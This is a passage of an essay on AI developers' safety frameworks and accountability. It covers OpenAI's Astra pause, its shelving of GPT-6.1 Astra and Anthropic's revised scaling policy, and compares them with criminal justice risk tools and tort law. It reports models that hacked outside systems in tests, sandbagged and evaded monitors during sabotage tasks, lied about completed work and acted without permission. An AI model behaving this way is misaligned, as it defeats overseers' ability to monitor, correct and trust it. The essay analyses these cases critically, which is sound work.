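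Read literally, though, the halt clause may never have required OpenAI to stop anything. It applies once a model reaches the threshold and lapses once the company has specified its safeguards. OpenAI declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient in the same post, so the clause was never in force. OpenAI deserves credit for acting three and a half weeks earlier, when a Critical rating was only a possibility. But because it was acting out of caution, it also chose how much to stop. It paused only the Astra work that fell short of the new controls, and smaller training runs continued. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, told reporters that the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see" (quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*).

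Other pressures may have contributed. According to TechSpot, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that failed to slow down just over a week before OpenAI's announcement of 18 August. Several senior safety staff had also recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, employees restrained the company in a way its framework does not mention.

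On 14 August, Anthropic had taken the opposite position, saying that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Its own models had hacked outside systems during tests, but they had not broken out; staff had given them internet access by accident. Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", so the two companies' models may have differed enough to justify different decisions, but no outside body compared them.

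It is hard to tell who at OpenAI made the decision, because the announcements use "we" throughout and omit what the Safety Advisory Group advised. OpenAI said in 2025 that the group gives its guidance to leadership, which makes the final decision, so Altman or someone he had designated was formally responsible. An official told Axios that the company informed the White House voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

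The costs are somewhat clearer. The monitoring overhead is roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored, which is the computing power used to run a model. Experts told Fortune that investigating the break-in had probably used computing power worth $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI reported "great cost" and delays to its research but gave no total.

Feeley found something similar in the lower criminal court of New Haven, Connecticut, in the 1970s. People accused of minor offences often suffered the worst penalties before any verdict, through nights in a cell, bondsmen's fees and lost wages. OpenAI too bore most of the burden of restraint before it formally classified Astra. This makes its restraint more credible, because at that point it could still have decided that Astra was below the threshold.

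OpenAI also adopted a rule that leaves staff less room for judgement. Its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff therefore have to prove that continuing is safe, which reverses the burden of proof on the eve of the Challenger launch, when engineers had to prove that flying was dangerous. The rule might well have prevented the confusion over the warnings that OpenAI received before the Hugging Face break-in.

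### The terms of Astra's release

OpenAI first released Astra to selected organisations and planned to give paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to more people doing defensive work. OpenAI monitors the model whenever customers use it with tools, and warned them that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks.

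Several test results supported a release. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark behind the Hugging Face break-in, to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its product safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of these tests, while Astra never did.

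However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra could more easily control what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without detection, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. In most of these tests, OpenAI had instructed the model to hide, so they don't show that it hides unprompted. But the results make a perfect score on the break-in test somewhat less reassuring and weaken one of the safeguards the release depended on.

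This is the kind of decision that Vaughan studied. OpenAI found an unwelcome change, recorded it, judged it tolerable given the other safeguards, and went ahead. That may have been right, and one such decision is not a pattern. It would be dangerous if OpenAI judged the next model against Astra's level of monitorability and forgot that this level was already lower than before.

The US government also examined Astra before its release. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said officials had not asked for any changes. The Next Web (2026) considers this less reassuring than it sounds, because the review was voluntary and developers need not give agencies more than 30 days of access.

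### The model OpenAI shelved

Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI decided not to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, which broke the news on 28 September, that the new model was worse than its predecessor in two ways (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

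No capability threshold required OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because the problem was the model's tendencies rather than its abilities. The framework was still somewhat relevant, since it requires protection against misaligned behaviour in models with strong hacking abilities, and OpenAI had said that models as capable as Astra needed a very high standard of alignment. But the company had not published a maximum rate of deception, so outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the framework's text. Jain said only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

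OpenAI gave up a product that was better than its earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. It has not said what it lost by doing so. The decision may not have slowed the growth of capability, since the company said it would focus on making future models safer and expected them to be even more capable.

OpenAI was more accountable for this decision than for the Astra pause in one respect, because a named employee gave specific reasons, although nobody said who had made the final choice. The decision is also evidence against normalisation, because the company compared the new model with the last one, found it worse, and did not relax its standard to accept it.

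### Whether discretion corrects the instrument or empties it

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra resembles what judges did in Virginia. In both cases people acted on something important that the instrument left out, whether a defendant's youth or a model's dishonesty. A company that followed its thresholds mechanically would have had no reason to hold the model back. Critics of actuarial justice who worry that officials will just follow a formula should welcome this use of judgement.

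The same freedom would have let OpenAI's leaders release the model. Because a developer bears the losses from delay but would bear only part of the harm from a disaster, it is more likely than a judge to err by permitting too much. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* makes the related point about Astra that the framework's real test is whether it holds under commercial pressure.

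A framework could leave leaders free to be more cautious than a threshold requires, but make them get the board committee's approval before releasing a model against the Safety Advisory Group's advice. They would also have to publish the group's objection beside their own reasons. This would slow some releases that turned out to be harmless, and the company might reasonably dislike that.

Publishing reasons would not be enough without the approval, because someone has to read the reasons and be able to reject them. Kentucky's judges also had to give a reason when they departed from the presumption, and they still returned to their old habits. As things stand, OpenAI could release a model as deceptive as GPT-6.1 Astra next year if its leaders judged the safeguards adequate, and nobody outside the company could point to a published limit it had broken.

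## Whether the actions of rivals excuse a developer

An AI company could defend releasing a deceptive model by saying that a competitor was about to release something worse. A parole board can't argue this way, because no rival board could free the same prisoner on easier terms. Anthropic and OpenAI both take competitors into account in their safety frameworks. The charge that risk management removes responsibility is strongest here, because each company can truthfully say that much of the danger would exist without it.

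### From a promise to a recommendation

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing a dangerous model if its safeguards weren't ready. It then rewrote its policy, dropping this promise and separating its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The plans still include the existing protections against biological weapons, but security strong enough to keep a state from stealing a model's weights is now only a recommendation.

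Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, because the total risk from AI depends on what every leading developer does. If one paused to build safeguards while the others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to advance the public benefit, and the world could end up less safe than if that developer had continued. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. It thinks the best remedy is for outside bodies to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

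Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, adds that the old policy discouraged honesty. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop, possibly for years, because defending weights against the best-resourced states is so difficult. Karnofsky felt great pressure to conclude that models hadn't crossed those thresholds, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

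Karnofsky also doubts that a lone pause would alarm anyone. After Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025, it spent nine months looking for better evidence, partly through a large trial, and still could not make a compelling case that the risk was high. He thinks a company that stopped on such evidence would look deluded and would encourage its competitors. He accepts that a unilateral pause might someday be right but doesn't trust himself to specify the circumstances in advance.

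Karnofsky wrote that he took significant responsibility for the change, which he had urged for about a year. He also held Anthropic responsible for making its earlier commitments seem firmer than they were. A parole officer who points to the file, by contrast, disclaims responsibility. But Karnofsky had no formal power to change the policy. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's trust.

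### What the escape clauses allowed

The old promise always had exceptions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the escape clauses in earlier versions of Anthropic's policy. OpenAI added its own escape clause in April 2025.

| Framework | Normal rule | What the company must find out about rivals | What it may or must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
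| Anthropic, 2023 | Adequate safeguards or a pause | There is an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe | It may loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Adequate safeguards or a pause | Another developer will pass a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | It may lower its safeguards, and would urge the US government to act |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risk | A rival has a highly capable model without comparable safeguards | It may lower its safeguards, on three conditions |
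| Anthropic, 2026 | The company's own plans | No rival is close, or every close rival has strong safety measures | It must delay its models as needed to meet a higher standard |

Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic keeps the looser standard unless it learns that its rivals are careful or far behind. It used to keep the stricter standard unless it learned that a rival was careless. Anthropic expects it will often know too little about its rivals to tell which situation it is in, so the looser standard will apply in many cases.

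The new commitments to delay are also narrow. They apply only to models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and one careless competitor at that level releases Anthropic from the duty to match the others. The duty that comes with a clear lead may rarely apply too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic has therefore promised no delay in what seems the most likely case, a close race with at least one careless rival.

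Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later changed their minds. They think that if Anthropic had kept its promise, it would have either fallen behind or used the escape clause and been tempted to understate how much risk it was adding. They prefer that it dropped the promise openly and published more about its risks. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still think the change makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other developers will copy the weaker promise without the added transparency.

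Williams and Freund also list things Anthropic could have promised on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases any model above a certain level of capability. These suggestions show a gap in Anthropic's case, because competition may explain why a company can't promise to stop for years, but hardly why it can't promise to get board approval before a release.

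### OpenAI's three conditions

OpenAI's clause concerns weaker safeguards, whereas the dispute over Anthropic has mostly been about pauses. OpenAI may use the clause only if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has acted as the clause describes. It must then judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Fortune reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

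A rival's unprotected model can make a developer's own safeguards less useful. Suppose 100 people a year try to misuse OpenAI's model and its filters stop 90 of them. If a rival releases an equally capable model with no filters, 80 of those 90 might switch to it. OpenAI's filters would prevent 10 attempts instead of 90, but they would cost just as much and refuse just as many innocent requests.

But if every developer had such a clause, they could all lower their safeguards almost to the level of the weakest. Suppose three companies' safeguards stop 90, 80 and 40 per cent of attacks. The first two could both drop to 41 per cent and still be more protective than the third. OpenAI's condition about overall risk ought to prevent a fall that large, but OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase in risk, and several small reductions could each meet the condition even if a single large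 one would not.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but the duty to announce an adjustment doesn't clearly apply when the group considers rivals in an ordinary decision.

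### When a pause raises the total risk

Anthropic's argument depends on a prediction that its rivals would respond to a pause by adding more risk than the pause removes. As an invented example, suppose developer A adds 2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe and developer B adds 5, for a total of about 7. If A pauses and B changes nothing, the total falls to 5. If A's customers and researchers move to B and raise its risk to 6, the total is still lower than before. The pause raises the total only if B's risk rises by more than 2 points.

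The excuse therefore works only if rivals, rather than carrying on as before, would respond to A's stopping by adding more risk than A removed. This could happen if B had relied on A's safety research, or if A had been the main company pressing for sensible laws. But B may be cutting corners because A is close behind, and might slow down if A stopped.

A pause might also persuade a government to act. Say there is a probability p that A's pause leads to regulation that cuts B's risk to 1 point, and that otherwise B's risk rises to 7.5. With A paused, the expected total is

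p × 1 + (1 − p) × 7.5 = 7.5 − 6.5p

This is below the original 7 when p is more than 1/13, or about 8 per cent. On these figures, someone should want A to continue if they put the chance of regulation at 3 per cent, and to pause if they put it at 15 per cent. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that might have prompted action on the collective problem, while Karnofsky expects a pause to fail in the present political climate. No leading developer has paused long enough to settle the question.

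The length of the pause matters too. Six weeks without A removes about 0.23 points of risk (2 × 6/52). If A lost so many staff and customers that B's risk was 0.1 points higher for the next three years, the pause would do more harm than good, but so short a delay seems unlikely to have such a lasting effect. Anthropic evidently thought so in November, when it accepted a delay of at least six weeks without requiring anyone else to do the same. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for such a close race. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't regard the delay as ruinous. The collective-action argument is much more persuasive against a pause of several years, which Karnofsky feared the old policy would require.

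Karnofsky also rejects the idea that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer that everyone hold back but none dares go first. He thinks some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If so, Anthropic can't rely on its example alone, and a binding rule for everyone becomes more important. Williams and Freund draw this conclusion and criticise Anthropic for doing less to promote strong regulation than its own argument requires. They wrote in March 2026, before Amodei's essays on pacing.

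### Harcourt on policing one group

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt made an argument with the same structure about police profiling in *Against Prediction* (2007). Police who concentrate on a group that offends more often have to pay less attention to everyone else. Offending in the targeted group should fall, but offending among the others may rise because they are less likely to be caught. If the others respond more strongly to the change in policing than the targeted group does, profiling increases crime overall.

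For example, suppose a targeted group commits 600 offences a year and the rest of the population commits 900. Police shift patrols towards the targeted group. Its offences fall by only 5 per cent, or 30, because many of its members have few other ways to earn money. Offences by everyone else rise by 10 per cent, or 90. The total rises from 1,500 to 1,560, but the police may make more arrests than before and believe that profiling works.

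Harcourt was writing about policing and punishment, not AI developers. Still, developer A resembles the targeted group, since restraint lowers its risk, and developer B resembles the people left alone. In both cases, a restriction that looks sensible backfires if the unrestricted side responds strongly enough, and there is very little evidence about how strongly it responds. Harcourt preferred that police choose whom to search at random, so that nobody could count on being ignored. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a rule that covers every leading developer, which Anthropic recommends.

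The parallel fails on responsibility. Harcourt's argument gives the police a reason not to single out one group, but a burglar from that group can't defend himself in court by saying that burglars elsewhere would have taken advantage while the police were busy with him. When Anthropic uses the collective-action argument, it is deciding how to restrain an industry, as the police decide how to restrain burglars, but also whether to impose a risk itself. The argument may justify the first decision and still leave the company answerable for the second.

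### Justifying a risk and answering for it

Philosophers of law distinguish justifications from excuses. A driver who swerves onto an empty pavement to avoid a child has a justification, because swerving was the right thing to do. A driver who swerves during a first epileptic seizure has an excuse, because swerving was not really a choice. If developer A's pause would raise the total risk, rival B's behaviour may justify A in carrying on, but it doesn't excuse A, because A understood the danger and chose to continue.

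A company with a good justification still owes people an explanation. Suppose A continues, B's risk stays at 5 instead of rising to 8, and A's model then helps someone start an epidemic. A may have been right that continuing was safer, but the people who fell ill can still ask why A believed B would respond so strongly, who checked that belief, and what else A could have done to protect them. They never agreed to bear A's 2 points of risk in exchange for a smaller risk from B.

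A developer should explain its decision to continue even if continuing was the best choice available. Explaining the choice doesn't mean accepting blame for it, and the explanation may show that nobody is to blame. The explanation is especially important when the developer earns money from its models, because it then has a strong motive to overestimate how badly its rivals would behave without it, and nobody can observe what would have happened if it had stopped.

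Marginal reasoning can also make a shared responsibility disappear. Suppose five developers each offer a model that gives a would-be poisoner the same help. If one withdrew its model, the poisoner would use another, so each developer can correctly report that it adds no marginal risk. The reported risks add up to zero, even though the danger would vanish if all five withdrew their models.

### Who has to explain the decision

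Anthropic has adopted several rules that partly prevent this. Its Risk Reports must analyse the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, and the company says it will acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk that already exists. If Anthropic were one of the five developers in the example, it could not simply report zero.

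Anthropic has further duties if it finds that industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with rivals. It must describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how much the comparison influenced its decision, any benefits of continuing, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. These explanations are useful, but the policy doesn't expressly require Anthropic to estimate how much more dangerous its rivals would become if it stopped, and the argument for continuing depends on that estimate.

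The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer normally approve a Risk Report by themselves. When marginal reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must also approve it. This is the strongest of the provisions, because members of the trust have no financial stake in the company and can refuse. But the policy doesn't assign anyone outside management to decide whether marginal reasoning played a major role. It also doesn't expressly require approval before a particular model is released. The board and trust approve a report that appears every three to six months and covers models already in public use.

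The officer's post gives staff and outsiders a specific person to question, which a chain of files and scores does not. But the officer also approves decisions about models, interprets the policy and proposes changes to it. Being able to do all three leaves the officer less constrained by the rules than someone who has to apply them as written.

Anthropic's employees provide another check. At least 200 of them must receive each report without redactions. They can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, and if a complaint is about the officer, at least one possible recipient must be a board member. The company also promises not to use contracts that would stop former employees from raising safety concerns. An executive would find it hard to convince so many informed readers with a weak argument about rivals, though many of them own shares or hope to keep their jobs, which could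 discourage them from objecting.

All of this makes Anthropic's leaders more answerable to other people connected with Anthropic. The public receives a redacted report and has no right to question anyone about it.

The policy also sets no level of absolute risk at which comparisons with rivals stop counting. If A added 20 points of yearly risk instead of 2, and its pause would raise B's risk by 21, A could still justify continuing by the same arithmetic. At that level, most people would want a government to stop both companies, and an explanation from A's board would not be enough. Anthropic could publish a limit beyond which it would publicly ask governments to halt the whole industry, including itself, and this promise would not require it to fall behind any rival.

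### The statement of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

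The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center cited the end of the commitment to pause and accused the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. The center's own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week and that the share offering raised over $81 billion.

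"Quietly" is an unfair description of the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced and Karnofsky defended at length. It does fit Anthropic's 2025 change, which excluded more insiders from its security standard. The statement's signatories also don't address what rivals would do if Anthropic stopped, so they don't answer the collective-action argument. A few of them have ties to other AI companies, including Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI, but many others are academics with no obvious stake.

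The statement acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but singles out Anthropic because the company presents itself as the safe one. That is a fair reason to treat it differently. Some people presumably took jobs there or bought its products partly because it had promised to stop if it couldn't make its models safe. A company that never made that promise may be just as dangerous, but it hasn't let down anyone who relied on one. Williams and Freund note that many people read the old commitment as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

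Constantin quotes Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, as saying that the signatories share an alarm at a company that has come to equate its own dominance with everyone's good. That concern applies directly to the estimate of how rivals would respond. Anthropic may be right that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead, but it is badly placed to judge because it is using that lead to sell shares.

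Anthropic had already faced a similar complaint in September, when a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company replied that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and has always been open about the risks. The reply may well be accurate, but the complaint was about absolute risk, and a company can have stronger safeguards than its rivals and still put lives at risk.

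Anthropic's actions since then are a better defence. It delayed its next model when no rule required it to, and it states in its policy that it would strongly consider pausing even where it has made no commitment. The principles for legislation in Amodei's November essay, as Mowshowitz lists them, include testing, auditing, and outside evaluators who work inside each company with much the same access as employees. Evaluators placed in several companies could compare their safeguards directly, so Anthropic would no longer have to guess how careful its rivals are.

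Even so, a voluntary delay is different from a promise, because the company can choose not to repeat it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that developers should respect their thresholds even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, "because that is what commitments are for". He accepts that a company may sometimes loosen a rule on good evidence, but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a release is pending. Karnofsky worries that a rule that is hard to change may turn out to be a bad one. A developer could partly satisfy both by tightening its rules immediately but waiting six months before any loosening took effect. This would let it correct mistakes while preventing it from loosening a rule to suit a model it was about to release.

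## How the law treats a company that has written down its risks

In *New Penology*, Feeley and Simon wrote that tort law, under which an injured person can sue whoever caused the injury, had become actuarial before criminal justice did. Courts had traditionally looked for fault in what an individual did, but Feeley and Simon wrote that this approach had given way to strict liability and no-fault schemes. Lawyers defended the newer rules as ways of managing accidents and public safety, and said less about individual responsibility.

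Rabin's *The Renaissance of Accident Law Plans Revisited* describes the same change. When the legal scholar Guido Calabresi published *The Costs of Accidents* in 1970, legislators were considering many plans to compensate victims without proof of fault, and courts were adopting strict liability for injuries from products. But Feeley and Simon overstated how far the change had gone. Negligence, which is a kind of fault, still governs most American accident cases. When courts judge a product's design, they often consider whether a safer design was reasonable, which brings back much of the older inquiry into fault.

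Parole officials seldom have to worry about either rule. *Martinez v. California* (1980) concerned a parolee who murdered a 15-year-old girl five months after his release. Her parents sued state officials, who they said had known how dangerous he was. The Supreme Court upheld a California law that made the officials immune. An AI developer has no such immunity, so a risk calculation that might protect a parole officer from blame can become evidence against a company.

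### Paying without blame

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. California's supreme court adopted this rule for defective products in the early 1960s, in the case of William Greenman, who was using a home power tool when a piece of wood flew out and struck his head. The court wanted manufacturers to bear the cost of such injuries because the victims could do little to protect themselves.

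Suppose a manufacturer sells a million tools a year, and ten of them have flaws that good inspections miss. If each flaw causes an injury costing $500,000, the company owes $5 million and can recover it by charging $5 more per tool. The victims get their money, and nobody has to decide who did wrong. Because the company can pay without explaining itself, it has, in the terms used here, liability without much answerability.

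Reason's *Courting Danger* (1989), a hostile account of this change, complains that the courts took away buyers' and sellers' freedom to settle by contract who would bear a risk. The objection has some force when a customer knowingly buys a cheap tool, but hardly any when someone dies in an attack that an AI model made possible, because that person never had a contract with the developer.

Strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity a company undertakes, as *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) explains. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes every reasonable precaution pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to do less of whatever causes them. Under strict liability, it pays for those accidents too and so has a reason to cut back.

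For example, suppose a new model would earn its developer $300 million but, even with every reasonable safeguard, would have a 1 in 20 chance of causing a $10 billion loss. The expected loss is $500 million. A developer that expected only negligence claims would build the model, while one that expected to pay for any loss the model caused would not. Strict liability would therefore make a developer consider whether to build a model at all, a decision that safety frameworks mostly don't address.

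This works only if the developer can pay. If it had just $2 billion, its own expected loss would be $100 million, and it would build the model under either rule. Insurers won't cover most of the gap for the worst harms. American courts haven't settled whether software such as an AI model counts as a product, or what would make a model defective when it does what a malicious user asks.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

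According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law*, most modern theory about accidents concentrates on strict liability and negligence. A negligent person has failed to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand turned this into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. If B is the cost of a precaution, p the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss, leaving out the precaution is negligent when

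B < pL

Suppose a developer could prevent a $1 billion loss by spending $20 million on monitoring. If the probability of the loss is 1 in 10,000, pL is $100,000, and the developer may reasonably skip the monitoring. If the probability is 1 in 20, pL is $50 million, and skipping the monitoring is negligent. The threshold is 1 in 50, where pL equals the $20 million cost of monitoring.

Precautions seldom eliminate a risk, so a court should count only how much they reduce it. If the monitoring would reduce the probability from 5 per cent to 4 per cent, it would save $10 million on average, and the developer could still decline to buy it.

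The negligence formula is very close to the cut-off for holding back a model. Its loss term, L, includes everyone's losses, so negligence law makes a developer count harm to other people, up to the amount the developer can pay.

Judges and jurors rarely do the arithmetic, but a company's own estimate of p, the probability of harm, can matter a lot. If an internal report put the odds at 1 in 20 and the company did nothing, the injured person's lawyer already has most of a case. An honest estimate of 1 in 10,000 would help the defence, though the lawyer could reply that a careful company would have known the risk was higher. The employee who writes the report can foresee this, and so has a reason to write a low number or none.

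Writing down a risk also makes it harder for a developer to blame someone else for the harm. A developer could argue that the attacker caused the deaths and the model merely answered questions, but courts are less receptive to this argument when the crime was foreseeable. A developer whose safety framework has a threshold for helping amateurs make biological weapons would struggle to argue that it did not foresee an amateur trying to make one.

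### Knowing about the danger

A company can be negligent without noticing a danger, but it is reckless only if it noticed the danger and went ahead anyway. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 text on which many American states have based their criminal laws, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding "a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Civil courts apply similar tests when they award punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant.

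A risk report can be strong evidence that a company was conscious of a risk, but a risk taken knowingly can still be justifiable. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient, for example, knowingly takes a substantial risk for a good reason. Anthropic's Risk Reports explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. In court, victims could therefore cite a report to show what Anthropic knew, and Anthropic could cite the same report to show that it had weighed the risks against the benefits carefully.

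It can be hard to say what a company knew when its employees knew different things. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), some of a bank's employees knew about a customer's large cash withdrawals, and others knew that the law required the bank to report them. A federal appeals court accepted that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew.

Before the Hugging Face break-in, one OpenAI team saw agents breaking the rules, and leaders who did not understand why this mattered let the tests resume. Combining what the team and the leaders knew would make the company look much more culpable than any person in it. But courts have been wary of combining innocent employees' knowledge to prove a guilty state of mind. It is also hard to say that anyone consciously disregarded a danger if nobody had put the facts together.

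### The Ford Pinto

The best-known written risk calculation concerns the Ford Pinto, a small car that went on sale in 1970. Its fuel tank was behind the rear axle, where a collision could puncture it. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* published figures from a 1973 Ford memo that compared the cost of preventing fuel leaks with the value of the lives and property this would save.

| Item in the memo | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
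|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| Cars and light trucks modified | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

The benefits came to $49.5 million, little more than a third of the cost, so on these figures Hand's formula would not require the change. The result depended on the value assigned to a life, and the benefits would have exceeded the cost at any value above about $690,000. American transport officials now use a value of more than $13 million, or nearly $2 million in 1973 money, at which the same calculation would have favored the change.

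Ford wrote the memo associated with the Pinto case for the federal safety regulator, which was considering a rule about fuel leaks in rollovers. The law professor Gary Schwartz explained this in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), correcting the popular account that Ford had worked out that paying the families of dead Pinto drivers would be cheaper than fixing the car. The memo covered cars and light trucks generally, and did not concern the Pinto's tank or rear-end collisions. Its figure of $200,000 per death came from the regulator and estimated the cost to society, not what Ford would pay in court. Schwartz also found that the Pinto was about as safe overall as other small cars, although it had a worse record for fires after rear-end collisions.

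The correction doesn't clear Ford. In 1972 a car hit a stalled Pinto from behind on a California freeway, and the fire killed the driver, Lily Gray, and severely burned her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. The appeal court upheld that sum in 1981, citing evidence that managers had known from crash tests that the tank was vulnerable and that cheap remedies existed. Because this evidence concerned the Pinto itself, it was much better evidence of conscious disregard than the famous memo.

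Prosecutors in Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three teenage girls died in a Pinto in 1978. For technical reasons, they had to prove that Ford was reckless in the 41 days before the crash, when it could have warned owners or repaired their cars. The jury acquitted Ford. A conviction would have cost the company at most $30,000 in fines, so it was mainly defending its reputation.

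Later scholars also doubted that anyone at Ford had coldly traded lives for money. In *Pinto "Madness" as a Flawed Landmark Narrative* (1999), Matthew Lee and David Ermann argued that the design resulted from routine work in separate departments, under standards that the whole industry accepted. Dennis Gioia coordinated recalls at Ford in the 1970s and later became a management scholar. He wrote in 1992 that he had seen early reports of Pinto fires and voted against a recall because the reports had not stood out from other problems. His experience sounds much like that of the engineers Vaughan studied, who gradually came to see damaged seals as normal. If Gioia and his colleagues had calculated more carefully, they might have noticed the danger sooner.

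### How jurors react to a calculation

The economist Kip Viscusi suspected that jurors punish companies for analyzing risks. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), he gave almost 500 jury-eligible adults short descriptions of a carmaker that had decided against a safety improvement. In some versions the company had compared the cost of the improvement with the value of the lives it would save, and in others it had done no analysis.

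The mock jurors gave the company no credit for doing an analysis, and tended to award higher punitive damages if it had. Placing a higher value on each life also led to higher awards. This is perverse, because a company that values lives more highly will pay for more safety improvements. One possible explanation is that jurors treat the company's value of a life as a price it is willing to pay, and think only a larger sum will change its behaviour.

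These experiments are weaker evidence about real trials. Participants read a brief description without hearing from lawyers or deliberating, and judges can cut an award, as happened in Grimshaw's case. In 2008 the Supreme Court declined to rely on a body of mock-jury research, including a book to which Viscusi contributed, because the oil company Exxon, which was trying to overturn a large punitive award, had paid for some of it.

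The mock jurors may also have had a reasonable objection. A company that knowingly leaves a danger in place treats the people at risk differently from one that overlooked it, and those people never agreed to the trade-off. But jurors who punish the calculation itself give other companies a reason not to calculate their risks. If jurors want to punish the decision, they should ask whether the company valued life fairly and estimated the probabilities honestly.

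A company can respond to this danger by restricting what its employees write, as General Motors did. In 2014 American regulators disclosed a 2008 GM training presentation that listed words to avoid when writing about safety problems. The list included "deathtrap" and "rolling sarcophagus", but also "safety" and "defect", which employees were supposed to replace with "does not perform to design". The regulators were investigating GM's failure to report a faulty ignition switch, which the company eventually linked to 124 deaths. Engineers who are told not to call something a defect will find it harder to warn their colleagues, though vague wording can't fully explain a delay of years.

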